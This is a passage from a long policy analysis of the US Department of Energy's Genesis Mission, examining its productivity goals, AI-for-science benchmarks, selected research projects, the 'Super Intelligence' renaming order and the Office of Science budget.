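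Gil's answer treats the worry mainly as an image problem. A successful fusion project would show that AI is useful, which many worried people already accept, but not that an agent with access to federal computers will stay within its instructions. DOE's rules for Genesis agents, which require emergency stops for equipment and human approval for risky actions, are a better answer than his.

### Three targets with dates

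In another 2026 interview, for Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission*, Gil gave some more definite goals:

- by 2028, quantum computers that no longer make frequent errors,
- during the 2030s, fusion plants that are commercially viable, and
- within ten years, 100,000 trained scientists and engineers.

The quantum target is the most urgent. Today's quantum computers make too many errors for long calculations. If each operation fails once in a thousand times, a calculation of 1,000 operations has only about a 37% chance of finishing without a fault, and one of a million operations has almost no chance. Engineers reduce errors by combining many physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, into a single, more reliable "logical" qubit. Gil told Nuwer that machines with hundreds of logical qubits were just a few years away. To make the 2028 target testable, he would also have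 to say how many operations such a machine should complete before it fails.

The fusion target spans a decade and depends on what "commercially viable" means. A plant that sells electricity at a loss could be a great scientific success and still miss the target. The workforce target, which averages 10,000 people a year, is easier to measure but depends on what counts as training. Someone who completes a two-week course could count the same as someone who earns a doctorate. DOE has been developing courses with universities, and Purdue was among the first to adopt them.

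AI could help with all of these, but they are poor tests of the mission's main goal. Companies were already spending heavily on quantum computing and fusion before Genesis, so either target could be met even if American science became no more productive. Biologists and chemists could also double their output while fusion remained too expensive.

### What would have to double

Descriptions of the main goal vary slightly. In June, Gil said the mission sought to double "the productivity and impact" of America's trillion-dollar-a-year research and development. Axios reported the goal as doubling the productivity and impact of R&D spending. SCSP, a policy organisation that interviewed Gil for its podcast, did not mention impact. In November, a year after the launch, Zhang still described the aim as doubling scientific productivity within a decade.

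Productivity is output divided by input, so whether it doubles depends on which measures of output and input are used. Suppose AI lets a laboratory complete 20 studies a year instead of 10, while computing costs raise its budget from $10 million to $15 million. If its staff stays the same size, its output per scientist doubles, but its output per dollar rises by only a third. Gil declined to tell FedScoop how much the whole mission was expected to cost, so its output per dollar cannot yet be calculated.

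Impact is harder to define. If scientists produced twice as many results and those results were twice as important on average, the total impact would be four times as great. Gil presumably doesn't mean a fourfold increase, but none of these versions of the goal includes a starting value for the number of results or their importance, or a way to combine the two.

Doubling productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7.2% a year. At that rate, productivity would be about 41% higher after five years. In a November 2025 letter, Gil gave the national laboratories only five years to double theirs, which requires growth of 14.9% a year.

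The downward trend in research productivity makes the goal harder to reach. Girishankar and Borges wrote that the number of researchers and spending on them were rising faster than outputs such as breakthroughs, in the United States and elsewhere. They mentioned several possible reasons, including that scientists have already made the easier discoveries. If productivity would otherwise fall by 2% a year, for example, AI and other reforms would have to add about 9.4% a year to achieve the same doubling.

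The goal also covers far more research than DOE controls. The budget of its Office of Science is less than 1% of the trillion dollars, and private companies carry out about two-thirds of the country's research and development. If the companies' productivity stayed the same, doubling everyone else's would raise the national total by only a third, and doubling the total would require everyone else to become four times as productive.

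Many companies are adopting AI for their own reasons, so American research might double its productivity by 2035 with little help from the Genesis Mission. To claim credit, DOE would have to show that its data, computers or partnerships produced gains that the companies' products alone would not have.

### How much of the work must get faster

Amdahl's law, applied earlier to the chemist's search, limits the gain for a whole project. If AI speeds up only 40% of the work, even 10,000-fold, a 100-day project still takes about 60 days.

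Turning the formula round gives the share of the work that AI would have to speed up to reach a given overall gain.

| Gain for the whole project | If AI makes its share 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 56% | 51% | 50% |
| 5 times | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| 10 times | 100% | 91% | 90% |
| 100 times | Impossible | 100% | 99% |

A hundredfold gain therefore needs AI to speed up at least 99% of the work. The 100-day project would have to take one day, including everything AI can't speed up, such as safety approvals and deliveries of materials. This might happen in a field where nearly all the work is computing, but it is hardly believable for research that includes growing cells or irradiating metals.

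Gil's official goal of doubling productivity is far more realistic than his hundredfold prediction, which is 50 times as large, because doubling would require AI to speed up only about half of the work. It would make little difference whether that half became 100 or 10,000 times faster.

The formula slightly understates the possible gain in productivity because it measures how long one project takes, and a scientist can work on something else while cells grow. If AI removes 20 hours of analysis from her 40-hour week, she could run twice as many projects, even if each still takes months, as long as the laboratory can buy more incubators. But if every project also needs time on the same fully booked X-ray source, the extra projects will wait in a queue.

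AI can also reduce the number of experiments. If better predictions let a team test 20 alloys instead of 100, the laboratory work takes a fifth of the time, even though each test is no faster. This is probably the best argument for the mission's approach, and it doesn't depend on robots.

### Can agents speed up every step?

Gil could reply that the formula assumes some steps stay slow, while agents and robotic laboratories are meant to speed up every step. If they did, the share of the work that AI speeds up would approach 100% and the limit would largely disappear. He hasn't made the argument in quite those terms, but it follows from what he told the institute about agents and what he told Nuwer about closed loops.

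*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems collected from experts in the field. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, while a physicist from a neighbouring speciality would need much longer. The agents could search the literature and write programs, but received no hints.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of about $2.30. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the other three models tested solved between 21 and 34. Without web search, Astra still solved 46, which suggests that it had memorised much of the literature. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions. If an expert's day costs $500, Astra made this kind of work more than 200 times cheaper.

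The researchers ran each test only once, so small differences between the models may be luck. A more important limit is that they used what they call "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist adapts a known technique to a new case. Before such a calculation, someone has to develop a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into something that can be computed. Chandra and colleagues found from experience that agents were poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original proved too hard. Agents had solved famous open problems in mathematics by then, but had not yet led a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

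You, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierPhysics*, tested AI agents on whole research projects. Forty-two physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks in theoretical, computational and experimental physics. For each task, an agent received a short brief, like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, and any data it needed. It had up to ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, do the research and write a paper. To pass, it had to get the numbers right and meet the physicists' essential requirements for the paper, which another AI system checked.

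Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 of 168 attempts (27.4%). Its numbers were right in 45.8% of attempts, so many of its failures came from the paper or the reasoning behind it. GPT-6 Astra, which had been almost perfect on the calculations, passed 23.2%.

The physicists examined all 168 attempts from one version of Astra to find out why it failed. They found insufficient rigour in 48% of the failures, weak physical intuition in 34% and trouble with the literature in 27%, with some attempts failing in several ways. A typical mistake was to check a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not reveal the error. The graders had also wrongly failed nine attempts, but correcting these raised the pass rate only from 14.9% to 20.2%.

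A 27% pass rate could still save a lot of time. The original projects took about 270 days on average, but the physicists reported only about 145 hours of research per task (a little over 8,000 hours in total), so they probably spent much of that time on other things. At Opus's pass rate, a physicist would need to check between three and four attempts for each good paper. If each check took 20 hours, a good paper would take 73 hours, half the original effort, but at 40 hours per check there would be no saving.

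This estimate is rough, and it is too favorable to the agents in one respect. On more than half of the tasks, none of Opus's three attempts passed, so trying again may not help. The physicists had also already found a question worth asking. But the estimate shows how much depends on the time people spend checking, which Gil's speed figures leave out.

Gil's reply works best where a computer can check the answer as well as find it. AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics partly because software can verify a formal proof line by line. Among the 26 challenges, the search for quantum algorithms comes closest to allowing this kind of check. A new reactor material is at the other extreme, because no program can confirm how it will behave after ten years of radiation.

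### Good ideas and slow tests

Some of the best stories in the mission's favour come from biology. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes how José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before the team had published its answer, Penadés gave the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind AI agent. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, and its top-ranked one matched the team's answer.

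This is strong evidence that an agent can find a good hypothesis quickly, but much weaker evidence about the speed of a whole project. Penadés recognised the right answer because his team had already done the experiments. Another team with the same list would have had to test at least the first explanation, and perhaps all five. Google DeepMind also makes the product, and one success isn't enough to estimate how often the agent's first choice is wrong.

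In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman discusses two papers that *Nature* published in 2026, one on Co-Scientist and one on Robin, a similar system from the nonprofit FutureHouse. Robin found a possible treatment for the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that often leads to blindness. Each system needed only hours for work that normally takes a team weeks or months, but that work is a small part of the time it takes to develop a drug. If a treatment takes ten years to reach patients, removing three months from the start shortens the wait by 2.5%.

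Gil's favourite example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He told Nuwer that scientists took 50 years to determine about 200,000 protein structures by experiment, and that AI expanded this to more than 200 million in a few years. That is a thousandfold increase in structures, but medicine has not become a thousand times more productive, because a structure is only one of many things a scientist needs to know to design a drug.

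AlphaFold also depended on those 50 years of slow experiments. It learned from a public archive that began partly at Brookhaven in 1971, and most of the 26 challenges have no comparable archive. Gil rightly uses the story to argue for long-term investment in science as well as AI.

### What scientists report

In May 2025, after an internal review, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it had "no confidence" in the data or the research in a widely cited study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). The study, which he posted in November 2024, had seemed to provide direct evidence of AI's effect on discovery. Any estimate of the mission's benefits that relies on it should be discarded.

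The best recent data cover how scientists use AI and how much time they think it saves. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of over 600 scientists. Nearly half of the surveyed scientists used AI every day. On average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

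Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week means doing the same work in 33. If the scientists used the extra hours equally well, they would produce about 21% more. That is far less than double, but growth of 7.2% a year would take a little under three years to achieve the same gain. American science could therefore be roughly on course for Gil's goal if AI keeps saving more time each year.

The figure deserves skepticism because the scientists estimated their own savings, and people often misjudge how long a task would have taken without help. Many of the researchers also work for Google, which sells AI. More importantly, saving time doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries. Codreanu and colleagues found that the bottleneck was moving to physical experiments and checking results. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reported a growing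 backlog of untested hypotheses. They also reported a shift towards safer questions, which would reduce impact even if productivity rose.

The backlog suggests that DOE would gain less from another million AI-generated hypotheses than from more robots, beam time and technicians. The laboratories are unusually well placed to provide these because they own the instruments. If the mission spends enough on this experimental capacity, it could be the mission's main advantage over the AI companies.

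OpenAI's own study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a special ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the work required more expertise.

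In a survey by Liao and colleagues, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The respondents had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, so they were likely to be optimistic, which makes the figure less impressive. Liao and colleagues also work for OpenAI, as employees or under contract. But they fairly warn that if AI speeds up only some tasks, the remaining ones may still limit progress. For example, every scientist needs to read and write, but these tasks rarely determine how soon a fusion experiment can run.

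### Better measures than computing power

In December 2025, Gil gave the House committee four measures of progress: computing capacity, data readiness, problem-solving and adoption. When a congressman asked about a timeframe, Gil didn't give one, although DOE had announced the ten-year goal two weeks earlier. In June he emphasised models built for science, along with advances in national security and the economy.

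His four measures are sensible for managing the project, since the platform needs all of them. They are much less useful for testing whether productivity has doubled, because DOE could buy ten times as many processors and clean up all its datasets without making more discoveries.

Two of them already look excellent, but Congress would learn little about Genesis from either. Nearly half of the scientists in the Google survey use AI every day, and Astra's score of 49 out of 50 leaves almost no room for improvement on that kind of problem. The mission could report great success on adoption and problem-solving in its first year, but the credit would belong largely to companies that built the models for other customers. Tests of whole projects, like those by You and colleagues, would be more informative because the models still fail most of them.

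Measuring research output directly is hard. DOE could count papers, but AI makes papers easier to write, so the count could double while the amount of new knowledge stayed the same. Patent counts have a similar weakness. Citations take years to accumulate and partly reflect fashion. Girishankar and Borges acknowledged that scientists and policymakers still had to agree on how to define and track research output. They suggested also tracking how long it takes to reach an insight in important fields, and whether more universities and small firms take part.

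Time to a verified result would probably be the best single measure. For each field, DOE could choose a common task, such as qualifying a new alloy or explaining an unexpected detector signal, and record how long it took and what it cost in 2025. It could then repeat the measurement every year, counting only results that another team had confirmed. Pacific Northwest's target for uranium alloy samples is already close to this, with a baseline from the previous three years. To separate the effect of Genesis from that of commercial AI, DOE could give some teams access to the platform later than others and compare the two groups in the meantime.

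Gil complained to FedScoop in February that discussion of the mission was "overly centric on the AI", since AI was only an instrument for science and engineering. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to the first measure he gave Congress, computing capacity in operations per second.

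## The call for proposals, the projects selected and the first reported results

DOE opened its main competition for Genesis research money on 17 March 2026. Teams drawn from the national laboratories, American industry and universities could apply directly for either of two kinds of award, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026).

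| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $500,000 to $750,000 | $6 million to $15 million |
| Length | Nine months | Three years |
| Letter of intent | Not mentioned | 28 April 2026 |
| Full application | 28 April 2026 | 19 May 2026 |

The official grants listing does not restrict who may apply and gives a slightly higher maximum of $16 million. Six DOE offices issued the call together, including those for basic science, nuclear energy, electricity and the cleanup of old weapons sites.

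Teams that do well in Phase I can compete later for a Phase II award, and the listing keeps the call open for them until 17 December 2026. DOE announced the first winners on 22 July, so even a team that started that day would be less than five months into its nine-month project at the deadline. The Pacific Northwest team working on algae, for example, has its first real test at month six, after the deadline. DOE has amended the call before and may extend the date. If it doesn't, reviewers will have to judge many Phase II applications on plans rather than on the Phase I results that a two-stage competition is meant to use.

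### More than 5,000 proposals

In June, Gil told Axios that DOE had received over 5,000 proposals, about two and a half times as many as for its next largest call. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) also reports more than 5,000 applications. DOE selected 278 projects in July, or about one in 18.

The winning proposals went through a "rigorous merit review", according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The department didn't say in the announcement how many people read each proposal or how they scored it. The review must have been hurried, because the department announced the winners in July, only 12 weeks after the April deadline. If three people read each proposal, reviewers would have had to complete about 175 reviews a day between them, including weekends. With so few awards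 available, small differences of opinion probably decided some of them.

In a July report, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that peer review tends to disadvantage bold ideas from individual researchers, according to AIP. He recommended "golden tickets", which let a reviewer back an unconventional proposal that a panel might reject. DOE's Office of Science announced a pilot of this idea in October, too late for the first Genesis awards.

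### From 278 projects to 297

DOE announced the 278 projects, which it also rounded up to "nearly 300", at the Genesis Mission summit in Washington on 22 July. On 8 October it added 12 Phase II and six Phase I projects and gave the total as 297. The three figures add up to 296, so DOE may have selected one more project between the two announcements.

The July release sorts the projects by the kind of institution in charge.

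| Type of institution | Projects led | Share of projects | Institutions taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratories | 87 | 31% | 16 |
| Universities | 168 | 60% | 142 |
| Companies | 19 | 7% | 157 |
| Nonprofits | 4 | 1% | 13 |
| Other | 0 | 0% | 14 |
| Total | 278 | | 342 |

Universities did far better than in December 2025, when the laboratories won most of the money. Companies were the largest group of participants but led few projects. Pacific Northwest and Lawrence Berkeley lead a third of the 87 laboratory-led projects, with 16 and 13 respectively.

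DOE did not break down the July awards by challenge, so only a partial picture is possible. The 26 water projects that its Office of Science listed in August make up about 9% of the 278. An even split among the call's 21 topics would have given each about 13, so water received roughly twice that number. Of Berkeley Lab's 13 projects, three are about materials, three about weather and water, and three about nuclear waste or old nuclear documents. The others cover mining, geothermal energy, fusion magnets, and software that manufacturers could run without help from laboratory scientists.

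The project count also hides large differences in funding. The largest July award gives one nuclear energy project $60 million over three years to help build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. That is four times the advertised Phase II maximum, so DOE evidently treated nuclear energy differently from the other topics. If the other 277 projects were all Phase I, they would receive between $139 million and $208 million in total.

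### The October awards

The 12 Phase II projects of 8 October total $159 million, an average of about $13 million each. Together, the 12 teams will receive about as much as all the small July teams combined. The table lists nine of the 12 projects.

| Leader | What the team plans |
|---|---|
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | A digital twin of the SPARC fusion device |
| University of California San Diego | A database of RNA structures five times as large |
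| MIT | Faster lattice QCD calculations in particle physics |
| University of California Irvine | MAESTRO, agents for managing geothermal reservoirs |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | AXIS, better electrochemical methods for extracting rare earths |
| University of Washington | Models that predict and design enzymes |
| Fermilab | AXESS, fast design of chips that survive radiation and extreme cold |
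| Lawrence Berkeley | MOAT-Core, shared software for particle accelerators |
| Harvard University | ASQC, error correction suited to scientific quantum computing |

In the Department of Energy's short descriptions of these nine projects, only the RNA project has a numerical target. Gil said the Phase II teams "have already demonstrated what is possible". The teams had earlier work to show, such as MOAT's Osprey software, but he can't have meant results from Phase I, because DOE had selected the first Phase I teams only 11 weeks earlier.

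Even if every small project received only the $500,000 minimum, the July and October awards would total about $360 million, more than the $294 million planned for the call in the grants listing. Later budgets will therefore probably have to pay for part of the three-year projects.

On the same day, DOE announced $30 million over three years for four robotics testbeds, according to its *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026). The laboratories will use the testbeds to develop robots and automation that other laboratories and user facilities can reuse. This is a sensible response to the shortage of experimental capacity, but the funding averages only $2.5 million per testbed per year.

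DOE also opened a graduate fellowship for about 100 doctoral students, who will learn both AI and a scientific field. DOE's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026) describes a four-year doctorate with one placement at a national laboratory or user facility and one at a company. DOE plans to spend up to $100 million, with $20 million in fiscal 2027 and the rest dependent on Congress. The first group is about 0.1% of the 100,000 scientists and engineers Gil wants to train within ten years.

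### Why DOE now writes "Super Intelligence"

DOE used the term "AI" in its July releases and "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in its October ones. It changed the term because of the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order Trump signed on 29 September that tells federal agencies to use the new name in official letters, websites, reports and other communications. Older documents still use "AI".

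The order uses "super intelligence" (SI) as a new name for AI. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), SI takes over the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. This definition includes programs that recommend films. The term, usually written as one word, normally means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. DOE has begun to describe MOAT-Core as a "shared SI platform", but the new name did not make Osprey more capable and is no evidence that any Genesis system has superhuman ability.

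Trump explained his preference on 4 December, saying of the technology, "It's not artificial, it's super." *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI". The legal definition may also change. The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new one, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Only Congress could put it into law.

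### Four of the selected projects

#### A digital twin of SPARC

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company in Massachusetts, designed SPARC, a compact tokamak, to produce more energy from fusion than its heaters put into the plasma. DOE wants the company's digital twin to simulate and improve the machine's operation.

A tokamak of this kind runs in short pulses. As with Princeton's planned twin of NSTX-U, operators could test their settings on the twin before each pulse and change them if it predicted a disruption. After the pulse, they would use the measurements to correct the twin.

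The early pulses will be the hardest to predict. Until SPARC has run for some time, its twin must extrapolate from simulations and data from other tokamaks, most of which have much weaker magnets. DOE set no public target for accuracy, but operators can check the twin's predictions against measurements. If the twin gives a 90% confidence range for each temperature, the measured value should fall inside that range in about 90 of every 100 pulses. If it does so in only 60, operators should not trust the stated confidence.

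One of Berkeley's smaller projects deals with a related danger in compact fusion machines. Their magnets need high-temperature superconductors, which carry very large currents without resistance. If part of a magnet loses this property, it heats up and can destroy the magnet. Berkeley's team wants to build a digital twin that combines models and measurements to estimate the risk in real time. MIT, Fermilab and Florida State University are expected to join the work.

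#### Five times as many RNA structures

RNA carries copies of genetic instructions and does many other jobs in the cell. Its folded shape often determines what it does, but scientists have worked out far fewer RNA shapes than protein shapes. The San Diego team plans to expand the RNA structure database fivefold and use it to train AI models. The hope is that biologists can then design hardier crops and more useful microbes.

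Of the Phase II projects, this one follows the lesson of AlphaFold most closely, because its funding goes to data first. The database would need to grow by about 71% a year to reach the target in three years. DOE's announcement did not give the database's current size, so the target still lacks a published baseline.

Five times the data would cut the part of the error that comes from limited data by about 38% if the scaling law's exponent for data is 0.3, but by only 15% if it is 0.1. The choice of molecules matters too, since a model would learn less from a thousand variants of one familiar RNA than from a hundred unfamiliar RNAs.

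#### Agents for Berkeley's A-Lab

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that makes and tests new materials. Its Genesis team plans to add specialised AI agents that draw on published papers, simulations and the laboratory's own results. The agents would propose a hypothesis about a material, have the robots test it and use the result to choose the next one. Possible uses include energy, manufacturing, defence and telecommunications.

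Berkeley Lab says the system "could accelerate scientific reasoning and discovery by 100-fold". An agent may well suggest a recipe 100 times faster than a person, but laboratory work limits how much faster discovery can get, as it does for Gil's hundredfold prediction. If a team now needs 100 attempts to find a good material, the agents would have to find it in about one attempt to make discovery 100 times faster.

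A fair test would give the agents and a simpler automatic search the same materials problem and the same number of experiments. The results would show whether the agents' reasoning adds anything to the robots the laboratory already has, and nine months is long enough to run the test.

#### Releasing old nuclear documents

Berkeley's HERALD project has the less glamorous but possibly easier aim of speeding up security checks on millions of historical government documents that might help companies design reactors. The software would scan text and engineering diagrams and link each suspicious passage to a specific security rule, but experts would still make the decision.

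The team will try the system on published scientific papers before using it on secure archives. This is a safe way to begin, but published papers should contain few secrets, so they can show how often the software raises a false alarm but not how often it misses something. To measure that, the team would need documents in which experts have already marked the sensitive passages. Misses are important to measure because a missed secret could end up on the internet, whereas a false alarm wastes an expert's time.

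### What the $5 billion consists of

Also on 22 July, Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the mission. The White House did not break down the total by agency or year, but several agencies announced their own amounts, which account for part of it.

| Agency | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE | Over $250 million | 2026 call | Research awards from its existing budget |
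| Department of War | Over $200 million | Fiscal 2026 | "On track" to commit from that year's funds |
| Department of War | Over $1.3 billion | Fiscal 2027 | Plan |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | $400 million | Four years | Award for 20 laboratories that AI can program |
| NSF | $83 million | Not stated | Six data centres for researchers, and planning grants |
| NSF | $100 million | Proposals due November 2026 | Competition to prepare datasets for AI |
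| NASA | Over $100 million | "Next few years" | Its administrator's estimate |

The figures come from AIP, from FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) and from Skinner (2026), who writes for the research-policy organisation SSTI. They add up to about $2.4 billion, less than half of the $5 billion headline total. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced a programme called Bio Genesis, which may account for some of the rest. The White House also counted datasets and research facilities among the agencies' contributions, so part of the total may be the value of things the government already owns.

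More than half of the $2.4 billion is the Department of War's planned spending for 2027, which depends on a budget that Congress had not passed as of November. Only about $450 million is clearly for 2026. The Department of War has described one part of its plan, a biosecurity computing system called DB-FORGE that it is developing with Livermore. Spending on DB-FORGE would grow from $30 million in 2026 to $150 million in 2027, so well over $1 billion of the 2027 plan has no public explanation.

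None of the items clearly adds to an agency's budget. On the day of the announcement, Kratsios said that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If the total falls while Genesis grows, much of the mission's money must come from other research or from relabelled existing programmes.

Some reports misread the announcement. Skinner wrote that the 278 projects would share up to $5 billion, and Stan described the $5 billion as funding them. That would be about $18 million per project, more than the grants listing's maximum for a single award. The real amount for the projects is about a twentieth of $5 billion. In October, the White House announced a still larger total, which included $2.4 billion for the consortium, according to Edwards (2026) in *White House Announces Over $6B in Science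 Initiatives*. The $2.4 billion matches the sum of the table above by coincidence. It consists of contributions from members, much of it in kind.

#### What the other agencies bring

FedScoop counted 20 agencies in the mission by July, and some of their data may be more useful to it than their money. NASA and DOE plan to use AI on over 150 petabytes of data from telescopes, orbiters and other spacecraft. The Environmental Protection Agency has records of chemicals in the environment, which health researchers could compare with long-term studies of patients to look for causes of chronic disease. The Department of Transportation will work with DOE on digital twins that predict when infrastructure needs repair.

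NASA said it was still "exploring" how its missions, data and expertise could help. NSF had gone further, with money for 20 laboratories that scientists can program remotely. At $20 million each over four years, they total $400 million, more than 13 times what DOE is spending on its four robotics testbeds. If experiments are now the bottleneck in AI-assisted science, these laboratories may be the most useful item in the $5 billion.

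Axios reported that DOE agreed in June to a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan, which extended Genesis to another country for the first time.

### Results from the first year

In its anniversary fact sheet, the Department of Energy said the mission had mobilised American science, secured billions in partnerships and "laid the foundation for a new era of scientific discovery". These are mostly preparations, because the Phase I projects are still running. The technical results that DOE and its laboratories have publicised so far come from work outside the 2026 call.

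| Result | Compared with | Reported outcome | Public support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osprey prepared an experiment at Berkeley's X-ray source | People preparing it | 100 times faster | The laboratory's account of one experiment |
| SLAC sped up a digital twin of an accelerator | A slower version | Over a million times faster | Gil's newsletter, without the twin's accuracy |
| The NNSA built the Aires Tide test vehicle | Traditional manufacturing | Seven times faster, at a fifteenth of the cost | NNSA statements and two reported flight tests |
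| Brookhaven found molecules that capture terbium | Not a comparison | Two molecules | Gil's newsletter |
| Brookhaven's AI model found particle tracks | The best other AI model | 96.1% of tracks, against 91.8% | A paper with public code and data |

Brookhaven's particle model has by far the best support, since other physicists can download it and repeat the tests. But the paper predates the mission and covers only simulated collisions. For the other four, the public evidence is mainly statements by DOE or the laboratory that did the work. Those statements may well be accurate, but outsiders cannot check a speed-up without knowing exactly which task the researchers timed and how well the faster method performed it.

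The outcomes also measure things too different to average meaningfully, and none can be used to estimate how much faster research as a whole has become.

The Phase I projects could provide much better evidence in 2027 if DOE publishes all of their results. Among nearly 300 projects, a few will probably report spectacular gains, some because the idea was good and others because the team was lucky or chose an easy baseline. If DOE publicised only those few, readers would greatly overestimate what AI did for the typical project. A table of every team's target, baseline and result, including failures, would take little work and be more informative than any of the five results above.

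On 8 October, DOE launched an initiative in metascience, the study of how research works, to help double scientific productivity and impact, the mission's main goal. The initiative is a first step towards measuring progress towards that goal. It came more than ten months after DOE announced the goal, so its researchers will have to reconstruct the 2025 starting point from old records.

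## The budget and the dispute over existing research

The Genesis Mission had no appropriation of its own in its first full year. Apart from the one-off AI money in the July 2025 budget law, DOE has paid for it from its research offices' ordinary budgets. Many nuclear physicists blame the mission for shrinking their grants, but Gil denies that his office is diverting research money.

The worry is slightly older than the mission. On 20 November 2025, four days before Trump signed the order, DOE announced an Office of Fusion and an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. Cho (2025), in *DOE boost for AI, fusion could squeeze basic research*, a report for *Science*, described fears that DOE would carve the new offices out of the Office of Science. One former senior manager told Cho that the change might be "performative", but he thought DOE was sidelining the Office of Science. By late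 April 2026 DOE had announced no plans to move programmes into the new offices. The argument since then has mostly been about money.

### The 2026 appropriation

Trump asked Congress to cut the Office of Science's budget by almost 14%, to $7.09 billion, for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*. Congress instead gave the office $8.25 billion, $10 million more than the year before, in a law that Trump signed on 23 January 2026.

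The Senate Appropriations Committee put the figure at $8.4 billion. The extra $150 million seems to be money from the 2021 infrastructure law, which DOE leaves out of its total. It probably went to Basic Energy Sciences, the programme for materials and chemistry, because the House Science Committee's 2026 figure for that programme is exactly $150 million higher than DOE's.

DOE's budget table for the office has no line for Genesis, so it doesn't show how much the department moved to the mission in 2026. The nearest public figure is the $250 million or more for research awards that Gil announced in July. It covers awards from several DOE offices but excludes other costs, such as laboratory staff time on the platform.

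If all $250 million had come from the Office of Science, it would be 3% of the office's budget, but much of that budget pays for running and building large machines. The Energy Sciences Coalition, a lobbying group whose members include AAU, counts about $2.6 billion of research in the office's six main programmes, and $250 million is a little under a tenth of that.

### The request for 2027

In April 2026 the administration again proposed cutting the Office of Science's budget, this time to $7.14 billion. The table in the Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows a cut of $1.11 billion, or 13%. The accompanying text gives $1.10 billion, apparently because someone mistakenly used the 2025 budget as the baseline. The coalition's figure is $1.26 billion because it includes the infrastructure money in the baseline.

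The cuts to research are deeper than the programme totals show, because the totals also cover operations and construction. The last column of the table gives the coalition's results for research alone. The House figures come from the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Programme | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | House bill for 2027 | Request's change to research alone |
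|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.18 | −31% |
| Basic Energy Sciences | 2.59 | 2.53 | 2.15 | 2.78 | −38% |
| Biology and environment | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.80 | −65% |
| Fusion | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.80 | +26% |
| High energy (particle) physics | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.12 | 1.26 | −34% |
| Nuclear physics | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.87 | −30% |
| Whole Office of Science | 8.24 | 8.25 | 7.14 | 8.53 | −34% (these six programmes) |

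Total funding for computing would fall by only 1%, but funding for research in applied mathematics and computer science, the fields behind much of AI, would fall by 31%.

The request also included $1.2 billion for the new Office of AI and Quantum. Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, reported that this money would pay for operating three AI supercomputers (Lux, Equinox and Solstice), related upgrades at the laboratories, and new work on quantum computing. It would come from funds that Congress had set aside in the infrastructure law for hydrogen projects, so it didn't count towards DOE's total request.

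House Science Committee staff instead described the $1.2 billion as Office of Science money reallocated to the new office. Zhang's account of the source is more specific, but the staff's description fits the overall effect. All the offices under Gil would together receive $8.38 billion, $116 million more than in 2026, while the Office of Science would lose $1.1 billion. The leftover hydrogen money can also be spent only once, but supercomputers need electricity and staff every year.

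DOE's table has no separate line for AmSC. DOE wrote that the request "supports" both AmSC and ModCon, and Zhang found a proposed increase for partnerships on AI for science and for test projects leading towards AmSC. AmSC's first $40 million grant was due to run out on 30 September 2026, so its users had good reason to want an exact figure.

### What the House and Senate proposed

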